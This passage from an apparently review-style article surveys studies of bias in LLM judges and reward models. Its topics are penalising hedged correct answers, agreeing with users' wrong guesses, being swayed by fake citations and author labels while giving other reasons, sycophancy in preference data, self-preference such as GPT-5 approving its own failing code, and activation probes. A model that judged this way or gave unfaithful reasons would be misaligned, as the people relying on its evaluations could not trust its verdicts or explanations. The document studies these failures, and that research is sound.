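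| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 5% |

Accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average, and every model preferred direct wrong answers overall. The only exception on a single dataset was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which chose the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers.

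That exception shows what a sensible use of tone would look like. On PlausibleQA, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 85% of the time when it could identify that answer, and only 24% of the time when it could not. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version on every mathematics question, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. A judge that used tone as evidence and checked it against what it could work out would not do this. Skywork's preference looks more like a fixed deduction for certain words, and the team could largely eliminate it by removing a single direction from the model's activations.

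Skywork-Llama-8B's other result fits this reading. It was among the judges least affected by confident wording in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, yet one hedging phrase lowers its accuracy by 27 points. A judge with a general preference for confidence would probably do badly on both tests. The comparison is rough, because the hedging phrase makes up much of a one-line answer, while a change of tone is less noticeable in a long one.

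Fein and colleagues also attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each correct answer and recorded which rating each reward model preferred. A well-calibrated model would prefer high confidence mainly on questions it could answer. The correlation between preferred confidence and accuracy was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for DeBERTa.

The penalty for hedging may come from human raters. Hosking and colleagues found that people gave the cautious texts the lowest quality ratings. But nobody has traced the penalty in these reward models to their training data, and a rater can dislike evasive writing without preferring a wrong answer to a hedged correct one.

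### Agreement with the user

A user's opinion can also count as evidence, since users are sometimes right. Fein and colleagues tested how much weight a reward model gives that opinion by adding a guess to the user's question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without the guess.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong guess | Agreed with a correct guess |
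|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

Ideally the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. A simple tendency to agree would raise the first column but leave the second at 100%, because the user is endorsing the correct answer the model had already chosen. Only AllenAI-Llama-8B comes close to that pattern. For DeBERTa, a correct guess from the user lowered accuracy from 100% to 60%, so mentioning any guess seems to disrupt its scores. Many of its original correct choices may have been lucky, in which case any change to the prompt would undo some of them.

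Giving way to the user is sometimes reasonable, even on these questions. A reward model counts as correct if it scores the right option highest, even by a narrow margin, and a user's guess could reasonably change a near-tie. But 58% of AllenAI-Llama-8B's correct choices are unlikely to have been that close. The team also found no simple way to stop the model from agreeing with wrong guesses without losing some useful agreement.

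Chatbots show a related bias when they assess a user's own work. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants from 2023 to comment on arguments, poems and math solutions. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to have written or to like the text, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. In another test, users attributed famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake, although they had named the right poet when asked directly.

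### Fake references and labels the judge does not mention

An expert's name or a reference is useful evidence when a reader cannot check a claim. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested whether judges give weight to fake citations. They had a model add a fake citation to one answer in each of 150 pairs. In one example, an invented textbook supports the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8.

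The judges' outputs were partly random, so some verdicts would have changed even without the fake citation. The table compares how often each judge kept its verdict after the fake citation with how often it repeated its verdict on an unchanged prompt.

| Judge | Same verdict with fake citation | Same verdict on repeat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% | 13.8 |
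| Qwen2 | 77.9% | 90.4% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% | 1.0 |

The differences are approximate, because the repeat figures come from a larger set of pairs. They also don't show whether the citation helped or hurt the answer that contained it. Ye and colleagues give examples in which a judge named the fake reference as a reason for its choice. They also cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who found that fabricated citations make judges less accurate. Neither result measures how often careful people would be fooled by the same references, and Ye and colleagues collected no human verdicts.

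When asked to look for bias in a judging prompt, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 each detected an appeal to authority 84% of the time. So a model can recognise a reference as a possible source of bias, even though such references can change verdicts.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) put the appeal to authority in the prompt instead of the answer. Their prompt gave two answers to an everyday question, followed by a sentence labelling the source of each. They then swapped the labels and asked again. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 62% of 100 pairs when the prompt attributed it to a human expert and the other to an unknown source. With the labels swapped, it picked the first answer in 44%. When the labels gave the years 2025 and 1950, the figures were 72% and 42%. None of the judge's written reasons mentioned a label. They referred to qualities such as clarity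 and completeness.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Swapping "educated" and "uneducated" caused a 74-point change in how often Qwen3-235B picked the first of two short stories, though only 13% of the reasons it gave mentioned education. The change for Claude 3 Haiku was 65 points, and 1.5% of its reasons mentioned education.

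The judges did sometimes mention the labels in their reasons. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned education in 76% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 58%. Qwen3-235B also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on these questions, yet swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points. A judge's reasons can therefore omit a label that changed the verdict and mention one that had almost no effect.

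The format of the test partly explains this. The prompt told judges to consider correctness and clarity, so citing the author's education would have gone against the instructions. It also asked for the choice before the reason, and because a model writes its reply in order, the written reason could not have contributed to the choice. The reason is better evidence of what the model treats as an acceptable reason than of how it reached the verdict.

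Most people would therefore accept the standard the judges state. It is harder to identify the one they apply, because labeling an answer as written by an expert can affect a verdict in two ways. A judge might count expert authorship as a merit in itself, which would be a concept mismatch. Or it might treat the label as evidence that the answer is correct, which is compatible with valuing only correctness.

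There is some support for the second possibility. Gender and ethnicity had small and inconsistent effects, while expertise, education and date, which can be evidence of quality, had larger ones. For five of the six judges, the date label also mattered more for factual answers, which can go out of date, than for stories. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, with a 71-point shift on stories. But even when a label is reasonable evidence, it should matter much less once the judge has read the text. A story contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge it, so a 74-point shift is far too large to be explained by reasonable inference from the label.

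### Whose approval counts

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy. A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward agreement, so models trained on human approval learn to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three large collections of human choices. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its grades matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of a sample.

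The table shows how much more often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF (crowd workers playing the user) | Chatbot Arena (actual users) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
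| Invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with users who are right. This qualifies an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that, in the HH-RLHF data, matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 points. The study included truthfulness as a separate feature but did not test whether the effect of agreement depended on the user being right.

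The Arena column is more worrying because the voters are the users themselves, and they favoured agreement most strongly when their moral or personal claims were invalid. We would expect this if people enjoy flattery mainly when it is about them. The three collections also differ in their questions and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Instructions can also lead a judge to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They asked Claude Opus to write a scoring guide for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model on the scores of judges that followed these guides. The trained model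 wrongly agreed in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite values. The effect was small, and the team had chosen the values to produce it, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values.

Claude's guide to social harmony may be a fair description of social harmony, but the developer was wrong to use harmony as a measure of a good answer. The judge can therefore have an accurate concept of harmony and still give bad verdicts.

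Human approval raises the same difficulty. A judge that copies Arena voters has no bias to correct if a good answer is whatever the user likes at the time. But if quality depends on considered judgment, the voters may be taking a shortcut they would reject on reflection. Nobody asked them to reflect, though, and developers who overrule users based on what those users would supposedly say later may just be imposing their own preferences.

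The user's request is often enough to determine whether a judge should prefer a flattering reply. Someone who asks whether an argument is valid wants to know if it is, so a pleasing but wrong answer fails by the user's own standard. Someone who shares a first poem without asking for criticism may want encouragement, in which case a judge is right to reward a warm reply. The hardest cases are opinions such as "modern art is just lazy", on which prompted judges picked the flattering reply far more often than uninvolved raters did. To find out whether that preference is a mistake, researchers would have to show people replies to their own opinions, let them hear the best objections, and then ask which reply they would rather have received.

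## Judges that favour their own writing

Developers often have a model judge a set of answers that includes some of its own. Researchers call it self-preference when the model picks its own answers, but the term covers three different cases. The judge's answer may be better. The judge may favour the answer's style, which is familiar because the judge writes that way. Or the prompt may identify the answer as the judge's own, and the judge may favour it for that reason. Favouring a style could be part of a standard of quality, but who wrote an answer has no bearing on how good it is.

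A judge's win rate for its own answers does not show which of these produced it. Suppose three judges each compare 100 of their own answers with a rival's. The true author is named beside each answer, and each judge picks its own 70 times. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Why the judge picks its own answers | Picks its own, true names shown | Picks its own, names swapped | Outside judges pick the same answers, no names |
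|---|---|---|---|
| They are better | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Their style is familiar | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| They carry its name | 70 | 30 | 50 |

The first column shows the usual win rate, which is the same for all three judges. Swapping the names identifies the judge that follows labels, and asking outside judges identifies the one that prefers its own style. A real judge can combine all three behaviours.

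*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a raw comparison can misstate a judge's bias towards its own model family. Judges from four families compared the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders. The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than judges from the other families did. Qwen answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other families' judges, while Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other families would suggest a 16-point bias in the Qwen judge, which gave the others 46.0%, and almost none in the Yi judge, which gave them 50.1%.

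Let b be the general strength of a family's answers and γ the extra support those answers get from the family's own judge. With four families, comparing one judge's verdicts on different answers gives 4/3 × (b + γ), while comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answers gives 4/3 × γ. In these data the first measure correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the answers, so it mostly measured quality.

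### Recognition and predictability

An early explanation was that judges recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which was its own. The models tended to favour their own summaries. Two models that each prefer their own summaries to the other's can't both be right, so we can tell that some of this preference was bias without comparing it with human ratings.

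Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text, and models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same correlation. The researchers say this does not prove that recognition causes the preference, since something else in the text could cause both.

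Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own writing because it tends to have low perplexity for them, meaning that they predict it well. In data from Chatbot Arena, four of the six open models that could be analysed favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Those four did so about equally whether or not they had written the answers, which suggests that they were responding to low perplexity rather than to authorship.

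GPT-4 had the largest bias score in the study, 0.520. The score is the difference between how often GPT-4 agreed with voters when they preferred its own answer (94.5%) and when they preferred the rival's (42.5%). The perplexity analysis leaves out GPT-4 because the necessary probabilities were unavailable.

A gap of that size can arise without self-preference. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. Suppose one vote in ten is a mistake, which is roughly what 81% agreement between human raters on MT-Bench implies if their mistakes are independent. GPT-4's answer would then really be better in about 97% of pairs, and most votes for the rival would be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with nearly every vote for GPT-4 but only 22% of votes for the rival, which would give it a "bias" of 0.78.

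### How much of the preference is earned

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the gap between a judge's scores for its own answers and for others' combines bias with any real difference in quality. It uses "gold" judgments from a panel of other models as a stand-in for quality. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, also in 2025, used mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: stronger models favour themselves more, but much of that preference is justified because their answers are better.

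In the remaining cases, the judge prefers its own answer even though it is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of these choices have little to do with who wrote the answer either. A model that got a question wrong is probably also unsure when it compares answers to that question, and an unsure judge will sometimes pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. So they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much less often the judge picked it. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers to reading questions a 35.3% chance of winning, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

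Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way and attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. The remainder varied by model. On AlpacaEval instructions, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models showed no surplus preference for their own answers, while the 7-billion-parameter model showed a surplus of 4.9 points and the 32-billion one a surplus of 11.9. A panel of three other models decided which of those answers were worse, so part of the surplus may come from Qwen and the panel judging quality differently.

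When a program can check whether an answer is correct, taste cannot explain a judge's bias toward its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges decide whether answers met specific requirements, then checked the verdicts automatically. On simple instructions, such as using no commas, most judges were slightly more lenient with their own failures than with those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically reliable for only two. On coding problems, when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark the test as passed if it had written the program itself as if an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen 3 model.

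GPT-5 judged 97% of tests correctly, so its high ratio comes from errors on only 3% of them. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in most groups of similarly difficult programs, so difficulty explains only part of it. A programmer who misreads a problem will write the wrong program and may then approve it because of the same misreading, even with an ordinary idea of what makes a program good.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

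Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to take quality out of the comparison without paying people to rate answers. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10 on five criteria, at a total cost of $77.81. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones in both orders, and the bias is

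$$\text{Bias} = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

Here ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. For the baseline, ρ_null, the team takes equal pairs by other models, designates one answer in each pair as the target, and counts how often the judge picks it both times.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
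| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable preference. The results for four of the nine that favoured other models mean little, because those judges kept their verdict in only about a fifth of the baseline pairs when the answers were swapped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its verdict in about 84%, so its preference for other models' answers looks real.

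The baseline can't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues intend it to. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so a judge that always picks the longer answer will pick the target half the time, as will a judge that always picks the shorter one. If a judge likes long answers and also writes them, that taste still counts as self-preference. The definition of "equal" also depends on what GPT-5 and Gemini value, although three human experts agreed with the method's sorting of pairs into equal and unequal 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases. The scores are best read as measuring whether a judge likes the kind of answer it writes more than GPT-5 and Gemini do.

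Self-preference was largest for dictionary definitions, even though they leave less room for style. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four language models judge 8,000 comparisons of definitions from five English dictionaries and the same four models, without naming the authors. Self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points. Real differences in quality may explain some of this, since one model could write definitions that every judge prefers. But agreement among the judges was only 0.357, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so they can't all have detected the same large differences in quality. The judges also picked the first definition 65.7% of the time.

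### Telling the judge which answer is its own

To test the effect of labels separately from that of style, Chae and colleagues used material that the judges had chosen but not written. They gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence story elements and had each model choose, 30 times, the 20 it considered most useful for a single story. The models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Because every set drew on the same sentences, no judge could respond to its own phrasing.

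Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher scores on average. Most of the difference was justified, because models that made good choices got high scores from nearly all the judges. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the team adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost every set similar scores.

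Next, the team took sets that a judge had scored about equally and described each one either as "your own selection" or as coming from another language model, whether or not that was true. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, and the true source made almost no difference. Six judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" sets, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others. The effect also appeared with research proposals, where the "own" label raised scores for novelty but slightly lowered them for feasibility.

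When a judge scores the same 20 sentences differently under two labels, the difference comes from the labels, not from an unusual idea of a good story. The label isn't useful evidence of quality, since a judge can infer little about how good a set is from being told it came from "another language model".

Model names have a weaker effect than the words "your own", perhaps because a judge has to know which model it is to recognise its own name. On one of their two news collections, Panickssery and colleagues found that the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the names when the team swapped them, but on the other there was no clear change. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that names slightly reduced self-preference. They had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each. Their bias score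 is the average position that the other seven judges give an answer, minus the position given by the model that wrote it. On a sample of 200 questions, showing the names lowered the score from 1.24 to 1.15.

### One standard applied twice

Labels can't explain the bias of 1.24 positions that Ansari and colleagues measured with the names hidden. One explanation, which doesn't require a model to have any concept of itself, is that developers train it towards one idea of a good answer and it learns to write that way. If it also grades by that idea, it will rate its own answers highly. Self-preference would then reflect a real difference between models in what counts as quality.

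The mathematics of training gives this idea a precise form. The usual objective rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving too far from where it started. The model that best meets this objective satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where π₀ and π are the probabilities of answer y to question x before and after training, r is the score that training assigns to the answer, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is the same for every answer to the question. The more an answer's probability rises in training, the better the answer is by the standard used in training. Real training only approximates this, and a model need not apply the same standard when a prompt asks it to judge.

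The formula also gives a reason to doubt that judges merely like predictable text. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assign about twice the probability per word to answers from their own family as to other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This seems to support familiarity over quality as the explanation, but an answer may be predictable to a trained model partly because training taught it that such answers are good. None of these studies measured each answer's probability before and after training, which could show whether verdicts follow the starting probability or the change. Pombal and colleagues, however, found that self-preference had little to do with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model, and more to do with length and how well a judge recognised its own answers.

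If judges apply the standard they were trained towards, judges from different families should disagree about the same answers, each favouring its own family's. Two models from the same family should also favour each other's answers, since their training was similar. The results from Ansari and colleagues fit the first prediction. The positions in the table are based on their win rates and bias scores.

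| Judge | Own answer beats a rival | Position it gives its own answer | Position outside judges give it | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outsiders did, by 1.22 positions on average. Qwen's bias doesn't show in its win rate, which is low. Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate, but outsiders placed its answers second on average, so its bias could not have been much above 1 position. The average bias was still 1.26 when the scoring criteria were removed from the prompt, so the judges were not just rewarding answers that suited those criteria.

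The second prediction also seems to hold. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answer, and Ansari and colleagues warn that it does not cleanly separate a preference for the family from one for the model itself. But if it gives both answers equal weight, the two averages together imply that judges raised their own answer by about 1.4 positions and their sibling's by about 1.2, whereas judges that favoured only themselves would not have raised their sibling's.

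Awuni and colleagues also found a family preference of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in all four families they tested, and adjusting for human ratings of the answers did not reduce it. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score one another's image captions. All 12 favoured their own, and some related models favoured one another's, which the team attributes to shared components and training data. Family preference can also have more specific causes. Refusals, for example, partly explain GPT-5.1's preference for answers from OpenAI models.

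Reward models are a useful check because they don't write answers. Fein and colleagues tested whether their five reward models respond to the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how predictable it was to one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. So a judge can favour one model's style and penalise another's without having written in either, perhaps because answers in those styles were often preferred or rejected in its training data.

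Three results count against the idea that a model writes and grades by the same standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred other models' answers in the equal-quality test. A single standard also predicts that judges in the unlabelled story test would like their own choices more than others did, and on average they did not. However, judges varied widely in this test, and the instruction to choose useful elements differed from the scoring criteria. The coding results fit a repeated mistake better than a shared standard. A single standard is therefore a good explanation for much of some models' preference for their own unlabelled writing, but it does not hold in general.

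Where it does apply, it is evidence that at least some judges have a different concept of quality from people, because judges that disagree about the same answers can't all agree with people. The mismatch is limited, since the judges in the medical study agreed on much of the ranking, placing Claude Opus 5 first in 69.3% of judgments and the two Qwen models last on average. They disagreed about answers that were closer in quality. Doctors have not finished rating the answers, so it isn't yet clear which judge's standard is closest to the doctors'.

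Comparing judges with one another also misses any preference they all share. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models choose between human and machine summaries of about 100 words. The judges rarely picked the human summary, even when the other came from a model with only a billion parameters. The study did not have people make the same choices, so the machine summaries may have been better. But if they were not, a panel of judges from different model families would share the error, and the panel would appear unbiased on every measure that uses outside judges as its baseline.

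## What a judge's internal activations show when its verdict is wrong

Several of the biases described so far look like readout failures, in which the model has the information for the right verdict but returns the wrong one. The evidence has been mostly behavioural, such as GPT-4 accepting a wrong answer to a problem it could solve. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also examine the activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did this for 50 judges. On a benchmark where most of the judges did worse than chance, a probe used their activations to pick the right answer about 85% of the time. Establishing that the judges had the right concept of quality all along is much harder.

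### A benchmark of attractive wrong answers

The judges did worst on LLMBar, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Each of its 419 items pairs an answer that follows the user's instruction with one that doesn't. In the 319 adversarial items, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction tends to look better. For 134 of these, the team found a second instruction similar to the user's, then paired a weak model's answer to the user's instruction with a more polished answer to the similar one.

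Zeng and colleagues then dropped the candidates that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand. Low scores on LLMBar partly reflect this selection and don't show how often judges fail on ordinary answers. But the labels are unusually good. Experts agreed with one another 94% of the time, and judging whether an answer does what the user asked leaves little room for taste.

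Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 small and mid-sized open models as judges. On the adversarial items, the judges' verdicts matched the labels 45.6% of the time when averaged over both answer orders. Accuracy was higher with a single order, at 48.3%, because position bias masked part of the effect of a preference for longer answers. Nearly three quarters of the judges scored below 50%, although the median judge reached 89% on LLMBar's easier items.

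### How the probe works

The researchers give the judge its usual prompt and stop at the point where it is about to produce a verdict. There they save the residual stream, a long list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. They do this for both answer orders, combine the results so that order cancels out, and compress them to 48 numbers, φ₁ to φ₄₈. A logistic regression then predicts which answer has the better human label:

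$$P(\text{A is better}) = \sigma(w_1\phi_1 + \dots + w_{48}\phi_{48} + b)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid. Training sets only the 48 weights and the constant b, and leaves the judge unchanged. To avoid testing the probe on pairs used to train it, the researchers train it on four fifths of the items, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every item has been in the test set.

| Method | Agreement with LLMBar's labels |
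|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always prefer the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe | 84.6% |
| Probe, with surface features removed | 68.6% |
| Probe, with surface features removed and labels shuffled | 50.7% |

The second row shows why the headline comparison is misleading. The right answer in LLMBar is usually the shorter one, so always picking the shorter answer, regardless of content, gets about 80%. Activations contain information about length, so a probe trained on these labels could learn little more than to pick the shorter answer.

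To test for this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features of each pair, including length, position and formatting. They used regression to remove the part of the probe's input that these features explained, then trained the probe on the rest. The probe still reached 68.6% accuracy. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 50.7%, so the procedure was not producing high scores from noise. On a subset balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%.

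The activations contain information beyond length that predicts the labels about 18 percentage points better than chance, but that information may not be about quality. In the 134 items made from neighbouring instructions, a weak model wrote the right answer and a stronger writer usually wrote the wrong one. A probe could score well on those items by detecting the more fluent writer and choosing the other answer. Nine features capture only part of a writer's style, and Mukherjee and Sitaram say that they controlled only for the features they measured.

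The probe also transferred badly, losing 29 points of accuracy when it was trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 without new labels. A probe that had learned which cues go with the right answer in LLMBar would fail in this way, whereas one that had found a general representation of quality should have kept more of its accuracy. Training on several datasets together helped, but on a dataset left out of training, the probe was only about 3 points more accurate than the judge's verdict.

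### Where the probe adds little

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the same comparison on seven other benchmarks. The first column below shows how well length alone predicts the human label.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy items | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
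| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe gains more on benchmarks where length better predicts the label. The correlation across the eight benchmarks is 0.90, using a simpler probe and verdicts from a single order. Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute this to surface features distorting the verdict most on those benchmarks, which leaves the probe the most to recover. But the same pattern would appear if the probe were only detecting length in the activations. On RewardBench 2, length alone predicts the label better than the probe does.

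JudgeBench is the most informative of the low-gain cases because its labels are objective and length hardly predicts them. The probe and the verdict are both barely above chance on this benchmark, probably because the judges could not work out which answer was right, so there was no correct conclusion in their activations for the probe to recover.

The probe also gave no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, a list of criteria. The test used 80 human scores from each of two collections of texts in Indian languages. The judges' own scores correlated with people's at −0.006 and 0.013, and the probe's at 0.017 and −0.053. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted no gain, because a judge can't favor the longer or first answer when there is only one. But the judges' scores were almost uncorrelated with people's, so their activations may have held no information about human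 scores for a probe to find.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied the same two collections with larger judges and, for one collection, far more texts. On whether the language was acceptable, scores correlated at 0.36 on average both between two judges and between two people, but at only 0.21 between a judge and a person. The judges evidently shared a standard, or a gap in their knowledge, that people did not. On a criterion with checkable requirements, judges and people correlated at 0.42, close to the 0.47 between two people. Training three judges on human scores for health advice widened their range of scores to match people's, but raised their correlation with people only from 0.08 to 0.13. If the judges had computed the right scores internally and merely compressed them in their output, widening the range would have fixed most of the disagreement.

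A prompt telling judges to ignore length and position helped less than the probe. Across six judges and four benchmarks, the prompt raised accuracy from 56.8% to 61.7%, while the probe reached 68.2%. On LLMBar and RewardBench 2, the probe was 17 points ahead of the prompt. Prompts may work better when they state the right standard than when they name the bias. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of rules, including one to put following the instruction first, and its accuracy on the adversarial items rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but GPT-4 could apparently identify which answer followed the instruction in some cases where it had chosen the other.

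### Decoding, influence and use

A teacher who marks essays only for handwriting will still notice whether an essay answers the question. If someone could read the teacher's memory, they could train a classifier on it, using a stricter colleague's marks as labels, to predict which essays the colleague would prefer. The classifier would learn from those marks which of the teacher's memories to use, so its success would not show that the teacher shares the colleague's standard.

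A probe trained on human labels has the same problem. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore separate three claims: that a probe can decode the human preference from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information the probe reads when it formed its verdict. They present evidence for the first two and say they have not shown the third.

The second claim was tested by taking activations from a run in which the answers were swapped and copying them into the original run. In the median judge, this began to flip the verdict at layers a little over halfway through the network. But a copied activation contains everything the model represents at that point, so the flip doesn't show that the part read by the probe was responsible. Judges whose verdicts could be flipped at earlier layers also gained no more from the probe than other judges did.

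Other research shows that what a probe can read from a model's activations may differ from what the model uses to answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, changing some activations altered the answer even though probes could read little about the count from them.

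Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers in which the right answer is always one unit better at following the instruction and one unit worse in polish. The judge multiplies each difference by a weight and adds the results. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the total into the probability that the judge picks the right answer.

| | Readout failure | Different standard |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on following the instruction | 1 | 0 |
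| Weight on polish | 1.2 | 0.2 |
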